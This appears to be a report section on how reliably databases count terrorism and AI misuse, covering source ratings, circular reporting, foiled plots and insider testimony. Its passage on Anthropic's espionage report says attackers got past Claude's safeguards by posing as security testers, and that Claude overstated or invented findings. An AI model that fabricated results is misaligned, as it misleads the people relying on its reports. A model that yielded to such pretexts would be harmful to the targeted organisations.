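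Coverage depended on an attack's type, timing and location as well as on whether it killed anyone. In a regression that accounted for several features at once, the odds that WITS included an attack were 6.5 times higher if it was fatal and 2.8 times higher if it was a bombing. They were also 1.7 times higher if another attack had occurred in the same district within the previous 30 days, perhaps because reporters were already paying attention. Attacks in heavily forested districts, where the insurgents were strong, were less likely to appear. The researchers suggest that journalists there may have tired of routine violence, lacked access or feared reprisals. Attacks in rugged districts were more likely to appear, which could bias the results of the many studies that have used news-based data to link rough terrain to insurgency.

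Research on newspaper coverage elsewhere has found similar patterns. *Why do some terrorist attacks receive more media attention than others?* (Our World in Data, 2019) reports that newspapers give more coverage to deadlier attacks, attacks on governments, attacks by Muslims and attacks whose perpetrators are caught.

News-based databases can miss even large attacks. Eleven of the attacks in the Indian data killed three or more people. WITS and SATP recorded all eleven, which partly supports the claim that large events rarely go missing, but the GTD recorded only five. Since the other databases had found reports of all eleven, the GTD's collectors must have missed attacks that were already in the news. Even a heavily covered attack can be left out if the people compiling the database don't search the right outlets.

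An incomplete count can still show whether violence is rising or falling over several years. Behlendorf and colleagues judged the trends in the four sources roughly similar, and WITS and SATP do show the decline in the police records over the whole period. Changes from one year to the next are less reliable. Between 2006 and 2007, attacks in the police records fell from 144 to 98, while the matched attacks in WITS doubled from 18 to 36. The researchers think WITS may have started using SATP as a source around then.

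### What the police records lacked

The police records were incomplete too. After the definitions were aligned, 32 attacks in WITS, 17 in SATP and 3 in the GTD had no match in the police records. That is about a tenth of each database. Ten of the 17 SATP attacks were fatal, so even killings could be missing from the police records.

More than a quarter of the unmatched attacks came from Khammam, a district with heavy fighting that accounts for 16% of attacks in the police data. The unmatched attacks were also concentrated in 2008 and 2009, and the researchers suspect that the police became less thorough over time. The police were also inconsistent about what they recorded. The original files include 23 burnings of the national flag, all from two districts in August 2004 and August 2005, presumably because certain officers decided to log them.

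The police also had a stake in the numbers, since the state government wanted to show that it was winning. Behlendorf and colleagues therefore do not treat the official files as a gold standard. WITS captured 32% of the attacks that the police recorded, and probably a smaller share of all attacks.

The police files did improve the description of some events. SATP listed the July 2005 abduction of two transport workers by members of a Maoist party. The abduction looked like terrorism, but the police record showed that the kidnappers only wanted a ransom, so the researchers dropped the case.

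### When the collector changes

A database can also show a rise or fall because its makers changed how they collect data. START's *History of the GTD* describes four periods of collection.

| Attacks dated | Collector | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1997 | Pinkerton Global Intelligence Services, a private security firm | Staff, mostly retired Air Force personnel, recorded attacks as reports arrived |
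| 1998 to March 2008 | Center for Terrorism and Intelligence Studies, with START | Analysts mostly searched archives years later |
| April 2008 to October 2011 | Institute for the Study of Violent Groups | Analysts recorded attacks close to the time |
| From November 2011 | START's own staff | Automated filtering and many more news sources |

Pinkerton wanted to warn corporate clients of any danger, so it tended to include doubtful cases. It also lost its index cards for 1993 in an office move. The archive searches for 1998 to 2007 could not find everything because some news sources had disappeared by then. By contrast, the 2012 reform increased the number of news sources for a year's attacks from about 300 to more than 1,500. Collection stopped during 2021, when the funding ran out, and the published data end in 2020.

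START tells users that differences in the number of attacks before and after January 1998, April 2008 and January 2012 may partly reflect these changes in data collection. In a small example from the Indian study, attacks in the police records fell from 451 to 48 between 2005 and 2009, while the GTD's matched attacks rose from four to seven. Most of the matched attacks date from 2008 and 2009, after a new collector had taken over.

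The number of attacks can change at the same time as a database's collection methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The GTD shows attacks in Nigeria rising from 173 in 2011 to 597 in 2012. The armed group Boko Haram was growing quickly in that period, and START attributes more than 400 of the 2012 attacks to it. But START had also become better at finding attacks everywhere, and it warned in 2013 that comparing the two years probably overstates the worldwide increase.

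### Did suicide attacks rise or fall?

In July 2014, news outlets were using the GTD to report that terrorism had reached a record high. Robert Pape and two colleagues at the Chicago Project on Security and Terrorism, which keeps its own database of suicide attacks, responded that month in Good Authority's *Government data exaggerate the increase in terrorist attacks* (2014). They argued that the GTD had undercounted attacks during the Iraq war and then improved its methods without applying the new ones to earlier years.

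*How to fix the flaws in the Global Terrorism Database*, a follow-up article in Good Authority, reports that suicide attacks in the GTD rose from 359 in 2007 to 619 in 2013, an increase of 72%. In the Chicago data, they fell from 521 to 423 over the same period, a decrease of 19%.

The GTD's makers replied on Good Authority that the two series were remarkably similar, with a correlation of 0.88 from 1983 to 2013 and 0.94 from 2003 to 2011. These correlations are weak evidence on the disputed point, because two series that both rise steeply over 30 years will correlate strongly even if they differ on which of two recent years was worse. The period with the higher correlation also ends just before the 2012 reform.

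The GTD team's argument about definitions is better. The Chicago project counted all suicide attacks, including those that were not terrorism, but only if the attacker died and two independent sources confirmed the event. The GTD included only terrorism, accepted a single source, and counted attackers who were stopped before they could detonate their explosives. The GTD team says that aligning these rules as far as possible brings the two series closer, especially in 2012 and 2013. Some of the gap therefore comes from different counting rules, and better searching can't explain all of the 72% rise. That figure still shouldn't be quoted as the real increase, since START concedes that the 2012 reform inflated it.

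Both databases do show that suicide attacks spread. In Good Authority's *Global terrorism data show that the reach of terrorism is expanding* (2014), the GTD team points out that the number of countries with more than ten successful suicide attacks rose from three in 2007 to seven in 2013 in both. Because the Chicago data show the same increase, the GTD's change of method is unlikely to explain it.

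Pape's team wanted START to publish each collection period as a separate dataset, mark the breaks on every graph, and run the old and new methods side by side for one year to measure the difference. They also argued that the government should eventually pay to collect the whole series again by one method. The GTD team replied that it had once published the data in two files for this reason and had then spent two years aligning them. It added that no amount of money could restore sources that no longer existed. Its latest attempt to reconstruct the lost 1993 data had recovered about 15% of the cases.

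That objection is strong against collecting the old years again, but much weaker against a side-by-side test, which needs only a current year and a deliberately restricted list of sources. The test couldn't correct the old data exactly, but it would give users some idea of the size of the jump.

### The attacks that never happened

The GTD can include a bomb that fails to go off, because someone attempted the attack, but not a plot that police stop while the cell is still assembling the bomb. In his keynote *Foiled plots* (University of Oslo), the terrorism researcher Petter Nesser reports that he and a colleague compared the GTD with datasets that include jihadist plots. They found that about half of all plots in Europe and three quarters of those in the United States were missing from the attack data.

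One of the unrecorded events was the 2006 plot to bring down several airliners flying from Britain across the Atlantic. Nesser thinks it could have killed more people than all jihadist attacks in Europe since the 1990s. The argument that databases record large events therefore holds only for attacks that succeed.

Foiled plots also differ from completed attacks. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots from 1993 to 2017, 82% of which were wholly or partly foiled. Bombings were more common among the foiled plots and armed assaults among the successful ones. People acting alone, without outside guidance, were behind only 14% of plots, but about 63% of those plots had some success. Someone who studied only completed attacks would overestimate the share of lone gunmen and underestimate the share of groups planning to use explosives.

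Omitting foiled plots also distorts comparisons between countries. If only attacks are counted, France looks like jihadists' main target in Europe. When Nesser includes foiled plots, Britain also has a very high number of plots, but its authorities foiled 74% of them, compared with 41% in France. A researcher who looked only at attacks might search for the causes of French extremism and miss that part of the difference lay in policing.

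Nesser began his chronology with a file of newspaper articles, so many foiled plots reach the press at some point. But information is scarce and uneven. Details emerge when arrests are made, then little appears until the trial, when the case can look quite different. A database that never updates its first report will keep the least reliable version.

Counting foiled plots also adds a new bias, because the count depends on how hard the police look. The sociologist Charles Kurzman told The Christian Science Monitor's *Terrorism in America* that law enforcement is involved almost from the start in a huge portion of plots. Of START's 121 plots, 12 reached the final stage even though investigators had known about them from the first statement of intent. In most of those, undercover officers supplied fake weapons and waited for the suspect to act. Some of these suspects might never have got that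 far alone. A fall in foiled plots could therefore mean fewer would-be attackers, fewer stings or less successful surveillance.

### Which biases carry over to AI misuse?

AI incident databases almost certainly have breaks in their series too. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024), a study by Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, three students at George Washington University, groups the AI Incident Database's reports by topic and notes that fewer were added in 2022. The students attribute the dip to limited data collection rather than fewer incidents. Reports then jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Using those two years to measure ChatGPT's effect on harm would overstate the increase, because the 2022 count is artificially low.

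The OECD monitor's counts could also shift suddenly whenever its operators replace the language models that sort the news. The operators could easily run the side-by-side test that Pape's team proposed by using the old and new models on the same month of articles and publishing both counts.

The preference for newsworthy events should also carry over to AI misuse, though AI misuse has no measure of severity as simple as a death toll. Chen and colleagues found that reports about robots declined after 2018 while coverage of algorithms with broad social effects grew, and they suggest that journalists' interests had shifted. This is weak evidence, because they had no outside record of robot accidents for comparison and their clusters cover all AI incidents, not just misuse. The AI Incident Database's Kosovo cluster is stronger evidence that attention affects what gets recorded. The Indian journalists'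 apparent fatigue also somewhat supports the prediction that AI scams will get less coverage as they become routine.

For now, the novelty of AI may draw news coverage to minor cases. A small fraud can make the news because the offender used a chatbot, so the gap in coverage between serious and trivial cases could be smaller for AI misuse than it was for Naxalite attacks.

Foiled attempts are probably even harder to find in data on AI misuse than in data on terrorism. Stopping a bomb plot usually leads to an arrest and often a trial, while a chatbot's refusal to help a fraudster may be recorded only in the company's logs. Counts of refusals would have the same weakness as counts of foiled plots, because a company that tightened its filters would record more refusals even if users behaved as before.

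Terrorism databases' good coverage of large events may not carry over to AI misuse. A deadly bombing is easy to recognize, but a huge theft can be widely reported without anyone learning that the thieves used AI. Terrorists also often want publicity, although Behlendorf and colleagues suspect that the Naxalites discouraged coverage of attacks on civilians, while fraudsters almost always want to stay hidden. The 36% coverage that the three terrorism databases achieved together would therefore be an optimistic guess for AI-enabled fraud. Violent attacks planned with a chatbot are more comparable to terrorism, because the attack itself will attract reporters and detectives even if the chatbot's role comes out much later.

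Fraud is easier to study through surveys than terrorism because it is more common. A survey that would find almost no victims of terrorism could find many people who had lost money to a scam, even if some of them couldn't say whether AI was involved.

Researchers could also apply the Indian study's method to AI misuse. They would take one year of a police force's fraud files, select the cases in which investigators found that the offender used AI, and look for each one in the AI incident databases. Police files are incomplete too, but a few hundred cases would show whether the databases are more likely to record cases with larger losses, and by how much.

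## How can researchers judge whether a reported case is true?

Databases miss many real events and can also contain events that never happened. In 1995, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Investigators learned that the sect had also worked on biological weapons, and the discovery did much to put bioterrorism on Washington's agenda. Milton Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, checked every allegation about this work. He concluded that each biological effort had either failed or never existed, and traced how false accounts spread from one publication to the next. Such claims are hard to correct, and a library catalogue's summary of his article still opens with the "discovery" that Aum had "produced and dispersed toxic biological agents".

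### How one source becomes dozens

False claims often look well supported because of circular reporting, in which several publications repeat a claim from the same original source, directly or through one another, and so seem to confirm it independently. Ten articles that make the same claim may therefore provide only one piece of evidence.

In *Death Cult Drones, Maybe*, Scheu and Bleek describe another Aum story that nearly misled them. The sect reportedly bought two remote-controlled helicopters and considered using them to spread chemical weapons. Dozens of sources mention this, so Scheu and Bleek assumed the evidence was strong. They eventually found only one solid source, a book by David Kaplan and Andrew Marshall, plus expert testimony and a US Senate staff statement that mentioned the helicopters but added nothing. About a third of the other publications cited at least one of these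 three. The rest cited something that had no solid source itself. The book gives a price for the helicopters and describes how cult members crashed both, but it has little on the chemical plan beyond a remark to the vendor about crop-dusting. The citations therefore gave the most apparent support to the chemical plan, the part of the story with the least evidence.

Claims can also become stronger as people repeat them. In 2002, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told US senators that Osama bin Laden was "pursuing a sophisticated biological weapons research program". A year later, he told them he had said that bin Laden "has a sophisticated biological weapons capability". Leitenberg (2005) points out in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* that the second version implies much more than the first.

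Leitenberg also describes an error that began inside a government laboratory. In 2003, after police arrested a group in London, a quick field test in their flat suggested that the poison ricin was present. Within two days, the laboratory had run 20 tests that were more specific, of which 17 were negative and three were false positives. But the employee who passed on the result told the police and the press that the laboratory had found traces of ricin. Two years later, a UN investigative group told the Security Council that al-Qaida associates in Britain and Jordan had come close to carrying out an attack with unconventional weapons. A researcher checking the British case could have cited the police, the newspapers and the UN without finding any evidence beyond one employee's mistaken report.

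### Scoring the sources

Gary Ackerman and Lauren Pinson at START had to judge whether reported cases were true when they built the POICN database, which covers politically or ideologically motivated incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from plots to actual use. They looked for a method to copy, but none of the 11 datasets they reviewed gave users a rating of the evidence for each event. The Global Terrorism Database had a four-point scale, but it was only for internal use. Ackerman and Pinson therefore published their own scheme in *Speaking Truth to Sources* (2016).

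Coders first score each document for objectivity and competence. Objectivity runs from 0 (systematic bias) through 1 (potential bias) to 2 (no sign of bias), and competence runs from 0 to 3. Coders look for warning signs in the text, such as emotive language or contradictions, and consider the reputations of both author and publisher. If either is biased, the source counts as biased. A terrorist group's own newspaper would get 0 for objectivity, while a state-run outlet covering its government's war with rebels would get 1. To score 3 for competence, a source needs a good record on both the region and the subject.

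Coders do not count a source as corroboration if it scores 0 on either scale, though they may still use it for background. They then use the remaining sources to work out the event's source-derived validity, a rating of confidence that the event occurred.

| Rating | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | One source, or several that are not independent |
| 2 | Two independent sources that agree on the broad nature of the event |
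| 3 | Three or more independent sources, or two with competing biases |

Under the rules on independence, articles count as one source if they rely on the same original material or share an author or publisher. Sources with the same bias also count as one, because they may share a motive to mislead. By the same logic, two sources with opposite biases earn the top rating. For example, if a chatbot's developer and a plaintiff suing the developer both report that a conversation took place, it probably did.

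Some doubts remain no matter how many sources there are. In one POICN case, everyone agreed that dozens of people had died of a disease, but nobody could establish whether the outbreak was natural or deliberate. Coders record this inherent uncertainty separately, on a scale from 0 (all sources agree that the event belongs in the dataset) to 2 (it probably doesn't belong, but somebody has raised the possibility). A scam in which the victim certainly lost money but nobody knows whether the caller's voice was synthetic would need the same code.

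In the last step, coders assess individual details, such as the date or the perpetrator. They add one flag if only one reasonably credible source gives the detail, and a different flag if such sources disagree about it. An event rated 3 can therefore still have a flag on the number of victims.

Intelligence services use a two-part grade for similar reasons. In the version common in NATO countries, an analyst gives the source a letter from A to F for reliability and the information a number from 1 to 6 for credibility. F and 6 mean the analyst can't judge. A plausible but unconfirmed report from a usually reliable informant would be B2. This grade distinguishes a lone report by a good source from one by a doubtful source, whereas source-derived validity gives both a 1 as long as neither source scored 0. Ackerman and Pinson's rating is better at exposing circular reporting, because coders must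 apply explicit rules about which sources are independent.

### What happened when they applied it

The trial covered 449 incidents from 1990 to 2010 and 3,290 sources. Excluding bad sources made little difference, since at most 40 scored 0 on either scale. Checking for independence mattered far more, because the coders marked 29% of the sources they could obtain as "inherited", meaning that the document depended on another source or came from an institution they had already counted.

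About half of the incidents, 223, received the top rating. When Ackerman and Pinson kept only those, the share of incidents in which the authorities arrested at least one perpetrator changed by 13 percentage points. Adding the lower-rated incidents back also changed where the threat appeared to be concentrated, more than doubling the number of incidents in Russia and Eastern Europe in which a group possessed a weapon.

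Ackerman and Pinson also ran a simple regression on how far incidents had progressed, on a scale from plot to use. The odds of reaching a higher stage were about 2.2 times as high in the Middle East and North Africa as in North America when they included all the cases, and about 8.5 times as high when they included only the top-rated ones. Left-wing groups were no longer a statistically significant factor when only the top-rated cases were included. Ackerman and Pinson write that the same was true of cults, but their table still shows a significant result for them. They offer these models only as illustrations and warn against basing policy on them.

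The filtered results are not necessarily closer to the truth. An arrest leads to a trial, which produces court documents and more articles, so a case is more likely to pass the filter if the police caught someone. Ackerman and Pinson describe the scheme as introducing "a corrective selection bias". It corrects the data only if false reports are a larger problem than missed cases, and they assume that reporting on these weapons tends towards sensationalism. Leitenberg's examples support that assumption for biological weapons. The assumption is less safe for AI misuse, where many offenders and victims have reasons to keep quiet.

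Rating the sources added only about 10% to the time a trained coder spent on each case. In a training exercise, at least six of seven new coders agreed on the validity rating in nine of ten cases.

### One disclosure and many articles

The AI incident databases collect many reports on a single case, so those reports need the same check for independence. According to the summary of *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, Chinese officials used the chatbot in operations that included impersonating American officials to threaten dissidents, fabricating death notices and trying to smear Japan's prime minister. The summary attributes all of this to a disclosure by OpenAI.

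Under Ackerman and Pinson's rules, every article that only repeats the disclosure gets the same scores as OpenAI. OpenAI is well placed to know what its users typed, so it deserves a high score for competence. It also benefits from appearing vigilant, which suggests a 1 for objectivity. The event's source-derived validity is 1, however many outlets covered it. The monitor classifies each article and takes the majority label, but this doesn't help because articles that share a source tend to share its errors.

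The entry also has a problem that counting sources would not reveal. Its explanation of why the case qualifies as an incident, written by a language model, cites dating scams that defrauded victims and the impersonation of law firms, but its summary mentions neither. They probably come from other operations in the same disclosure. If so, the model used harm from one case to classify another. A coder should go back to OpenAI's account and separate the operations before rating any of them.

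Reporters could raise the rating by finding evidence that OpenAI didn't supply. A threatening letter that a dissident had kept, or an archived copy of a false death notice, would be independent evidence that the intimidation took place, though neither would show that ChatGPT wrote the text.

### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed a hacking operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company reported that the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations and used Claude to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The AI Incident Database has linked 34 reports to the case, including Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), but most of what is publicly known about the operation still comes from Anthropic.

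Security researchers objected that they couldn't check Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that let other defenders look for the same intruder. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing tools could already detect them. A consultant quoted by The Stack also complained about the missing indicators and rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often humans had to step in, or how reliable the output was.

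Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with, but hadn't wanted to release them publicly. He supported the link to China by citing infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop work on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

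His reply is reasonable as security practice, since hackers can also learn from published indicators what to change, but it doesn't help a researcher much. A recipient outside Anthropic may have confirmed the attack, but a coder can't count it as a source unless it publishes what it found. The rating should stay at 1, with flags on the attribution and on the 80 to 90% figure.

None of the criticisms above shows that the report is false, and some of its contents are awkward for Anthropic. The company admits that the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers. It also reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Admissions like these make an account more believable, but Ackerman and Pinson's scheme has no code for them.

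Because Claude made false claims, a log entry in which it reports a successful break-in does not prove that one happened. Anthropic's investigators validated only "a handful" of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets. But an otherwise careful CyberScoop article opened by saying Anthropic had claimed that the group used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations".

This example shows a weakness in one of Ackerman and Pinson's rules. When credible sources disagree, their coders generally prefer the most recent one, because later reports tend to be better on details such as deaths and perpetrators. A coder who applied that rule mechanically to a follow-up article could change the number of victims from a handful to 30. If the later source got the detail from the earlier one, the coder should use the earlier source.

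### An operation that two companies saw

One case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is better corroborated. Anthropic describes an espionage actor that tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to route guests' traffic through its own servers, where it could offer them malware. Microsoft (2026) had described such a campaign on 31 July under the name CaptiveCrunch, and Anthropic says the method is the same.

Anthropic could see what the operators asked Claude to do, while Microsoft analysed the malware and the traffic redirection. But Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating during its investigation, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Microsoft also credits another company, ReliaQuest, which had reported part of the activity on 23 July.

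A single rating for the whole case would hide how much the evidence varies from one detail to another.

| Detail | Who reports what | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with hotel Wi-Fi | ReliaQuest, Microsoft and Anthropic all report it | Corroborated |
| Perpetrator | Microsoft and Anthropic point to Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service; press coverage has ReliaQuest linking a similar campaign to a military intelligence group | Discrepancy |
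| Start of the Wi-Fi attacks | Microsoft gives early May 2026; a Thai government bulletin gives June | Discrepancy |
| Use of AI | Anthropic reports it at every stage; Microsoft in "a significant portion" of operations | Corroborated in outline, but not independently |
| Theft from makers of drone components | Anthropic alone | Uncorroborated |

The conflict over the perpetrator comes from CPO Magazine, which reports ReliaQuest's view second-hand. Microsoft had described a similar operation by the military intelligence group in April, so someone may have confused the two. A coder should check ReliaQuest's own account before deciding. The agreement between Anthropic and Microsoft is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic describes its attribution as consistent with public reporting, which includes Microsoft's. Anthropic does add some evidence of its own, such as a Russian-speaking operator.

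The June date comes from ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026). The bulletin appeared four days after ReliaQuest's report and credits unnamed security researchers, so it is probably a retelling. The two dates may just be when each company first noticed the attacks.

Microsoft offers one clue that AI was used that doesn't depend on Anthropic. The comments in one of the malicious programs were so full and consistent that its author might have used an AI coding tool. The clue is weak because careful programmers also write comments like these.

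The overall rating depends on how strictly a coder reads the rule about shared bias. ReliaQuest, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell products that benefit from public concern about hacking. If the coder treats that as a shared bias, the three companies count as one source and the case gets a 1. Otherwise, the Wi-Fi attacks get a 3. The higher rating seems right for the attacks themselves, because an interest in selling security products doesn't explain well why three companies would describe the same tampering in such detail. The extent of AI use should get a lower rating.

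### The price of strictness

Researchers who accept only cases with a rating of 2 or 3 risk excluding true ones. Ackerman and Pinson set this problem aside in a footnote, but it is too large to ignore for AI misuse, because a blocked attempt often leaves no trace outside the company's logs and the offender is unlikely to corroborate the story.

Suppose a researcher requires two independent sources for each case in a database of 110 reported cases. Ten of the cases are false, 60 are real scams with victims, and 40 are real attempts that a company blocked. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

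| | All cases | Two or more sources |
|---|---|---|
| Completed scams | 60 | 42 |
| Blocked attempts | 40 | 2 |
| False reports | 10 | 1 |
| Share of cases that are true | 91% | 98% |
| Blocked attempts as a share of true cases | 40% | 5% |

The filter removes nine false reports and 56 true ones. Worse, it removes almost all reports of blocked attempts, so anyone using the filtered data would conclude that safeguards hardly ever work. The unfiltered list would give a much better estimate of how often attempts succeed, even with its ten false cases.

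Researchers should keep every case that meets a minimum standard, publish its rating, and let users repeat their analysis at each threshold. Ackerman and Pinson also favour this approach. Being able to repeat the analysis is the main advantage of including ratings in the data instead of quietly dropping doubtful cases. If a result holds at every threshold, the disputed cases don't matter much. If it changes, as the apprehension rate did, users should see both figures.

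Ratings should also carry a date, because new evidence may emerge. On 23 July 2026, the evidence for the hotel Wi-Fi campaign rested on ReliaQuest's account. Microsoft published its report eight days later, and in September Anthropic's report added that the operators had used Claude. Researchers who had rejected the case from their database in July might never have looked at it again.

When only an AI company can see the evidence for a case, outsiders need a way to inspect it without publishing it. The company could let an auditor read the relevant logs under a confidentiality agreement and report which claims they support. The organisations that received Anthropic's indicators could report whether they found matching activity on their own networks, without naming the servers. Either report would give a coder a second source. Researchers can also find and interview people who took part, as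 they later did with members of Aum.

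## How far can defectors and other insiders be trusted?

In 1991, Saddam Hussein ordered his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, to destroy Iraq's biological weapons. Only a handful of advisers knew of some of Saddam's decisions to give up weapons, according to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, an official American inquiry into intelligence failures before the Iraq war. Kamil fled to Jordan in 1995 and told UN inspectors that the weapons were gone. Western governments gave much more emphasis to his revelations about what Iraq had built before 1991 than to this claim. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed the weapons.

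People who belonged to or worked for an organisation can report failures, intentions and abandoned plans that don't appear in any newspaper or company log. A former scammer may know that his gang tried voice cloning and gave it up, a fact that nobody else has reason to write down.

Insiders can also be wrong for many reasons. A government may offer asylum or a shorter sentence to someone with a useful story, and a publisher may pay for a dramatic one. Memories fade and mix with what the witness read later. Most members of a secretive group see only their own part of it and guess the rest. Interviewers can suggest answers without meaning to. In a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, students watched a film of a car crash. Those asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other estimated about 41 miles an hour, while those asked the same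 question with the word "hit" estimated 34. The people who leave a group and agree to talk may also differ from those who stay.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the human-intelligence service of the US Defense Department passed on almost 100 reports from him alleging that Iraq was producing biological weapons in mobile facilities. Largely because of him, American intelligence agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to stating with "high confidence" that it had them. Investigators found no such facilities after the war.

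The Americans had little chance to question him. German intelligence interviewed him and refused them direct access, saying that he would not speak to Americans and knew no English. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, found his English excellent. The Defense Department's intelligence service made no attempt to vet him, because it saw itself as a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts who read the reports. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and they found that it was. The official estimate of October 2002 then described him as "credible". The WMD Commission thinks the word was meant to refer only to technical plausibility, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he himself could be trusted.

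The estimate also attributed the claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources. Besides the main source, three people had supplied one report each. American officials had already declared one of the three a fabricator, and another took back his statement in 2003. Analysts pointed to other evidence that places described by the main source were real. A sceptical CIA officer objected that this showed only that the source had been there, and that he could have got some of his information from published material.

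The same officer noticed that the source's reports improved over time, and that he became less helpful once he had the equivalent of a green card. The CIA later suspected that he had lied to gain asylum. In 2011, he told the Guardian that he had wanted to help bring down Saddam's government. Both motives may have played a part, but his own explanation may be unreliable because he had lied before.

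Records and other witnesses eventually disproved the story. Curveball claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident at a production site killed 12 workers. His relatives said he was outside Iraq at the time, and travel records confirmed it. He said his office had begun the secret programme in 1995, but his supervisors said they had fired him that year. The supposed designers of the project had never heard of him.

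Some of the contrary evidence was available before the war. In 2001, two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route the mobile units supposedly took. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. People can explain away any contrary evidence this way, so a researcher who relies on an insider should write down in advance what evidence would count against the insider's claim.

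It is not even clear what Curveball said. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five senior German intelligence officials insisted that he had never claimed to produce germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. That is hard to reconcile with the accident he reportedly described. Translation and summary may have exaggerated his claims, or the officials may have had an interest in remembering their warnings as clearer than they were. In January 2003, less than two weeks before Secretary of State Colin Powell used the material at the UN, the CIA was still asking for transcripts of the questions and answers.

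### A reliable witness on one subject

Ken Alibek had much better access to what he described. He had been first deputy head of Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union under civilian cover, and he moved to the United States in 1992. Historians still value his account of how the programme worked and how large it was. Independent evidence also supports it. Vladimir Pasechnik, another senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described the same organisation. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and American officials later visited the plant in Kazakhstan that Alibek had once run.

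Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), also covers events he knew about only from other people, such as the 1979 leak of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, which killed dozens of people. He dates the leak to the last Friday in March. Matthew Meselson and colleagues (*Science*, 1994) compared the victims' movements with weather records and dated it to Monday 2 April. Alibek was right that the plant was the source, which Soviet officials had denied for years, but probably wrong about the day.

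Before the 2003 invasion, Alibek also warned that Iraq had biological weapons, possibly including smallpox. His expertise made the warning sound authoritative, but he had never worked in Iraq's programme and was making an inference as an outside expert. Investigators found no such weapons. A single reliability rating for Alibek would either discredit his account of Biopreparat or give his views on Iraq too much weight.

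### Interviews on death row

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) bases much of its history of the sect's weapons programmes on interviews with, and letters from, former members, several of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told VICE that he had asked Japanese officials to pass his requests to prisoners and that some had agreed.

The interviews were valuable mainly because they covered the biological programme, which had failed. Bleek explains in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned the key members about it in any detail. The authorities had concentrated on the chemical attacks, which had killed people. Bleek worked on the interview project in its early stages, so his praise for it is not independent.

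Danzig and colleagues report that their prison interviews were limited to 30 minutes at first and never lasted more than an hour, and that they could not record them. The conversations moved between Japanese and English, and only two members of the team could follow them in full. Without recordings, nobody can now check how an interviewer phrased a question or whether a translator softened an answer.

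The researchers compared the members' accounts with one another and with published sources, pointed out contradictions, and labelled their own hypotheses. They also looked for evidence that didn't depend on anyone's memory. In 2010, at their request, the geneticist Paul Keim re-examined a sample from one of the sect's failed attacks. It was a harmless vaccine strain that closely matched one held at the university where the head of the biological programme had studied. The match supports the researchers' theory about where the sect got its material, but doesn't show who handed it over.

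Danzig and his colleagues couldn't check everything that Aum Shinrikyo's members told them. From one member's memory of the equipment and of about 50 batches, they calculated that the sect had made 450 metric tons of a liquid that turned out to be useless, but they found no production records. If the member remembered twice as many batches as there were, the estimate would be twice the true amount. Bleek suggests treating the recollections with some skepticism, though he adds that the sect had the money and land for large facilities. Danzig told VICE that he had put another claim, that the sect tested a chemical weapon on sheep in Australia, in the "unknown category" because he could not get the police report.

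Danzig and colleagues could not interview the two men who probably knew most about the sect's weapons work. The head of the biological programme declined to talk, and an assassin had killed Hideo Murai, the sect's second in command, in 1995. *A Pivotal Year* notes that investigators lost a valuable source when he died. Danzig's team depended heavily on Tomomasa Nakagawa, the personal doctor of the sect's leader, who had seen the weapons work only intermittently. Even if Nakagawa was completely honest, their history probably gives too much space to what he happened to see.

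Further interviews corrected one mistake. The first edition of the study, published in 2011, concluded that Aum's mass-production method had yielded a small amount of nerve agent. The second edition found that the sect had made considerable amounts in a laboratory but had never got its factory to work. The first edition had therefore overstated the sect's progress toward industrial production.

In a letter on 22 February 2017, Nakagawa correctly suggested that Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, might have died from the nerve agent VX. Malaysian police announced the same finding two days later, The Japan Times (2017) reported. The letter is good evidence that he understood the poison, but not that he accurately remembered quantities from 1990.

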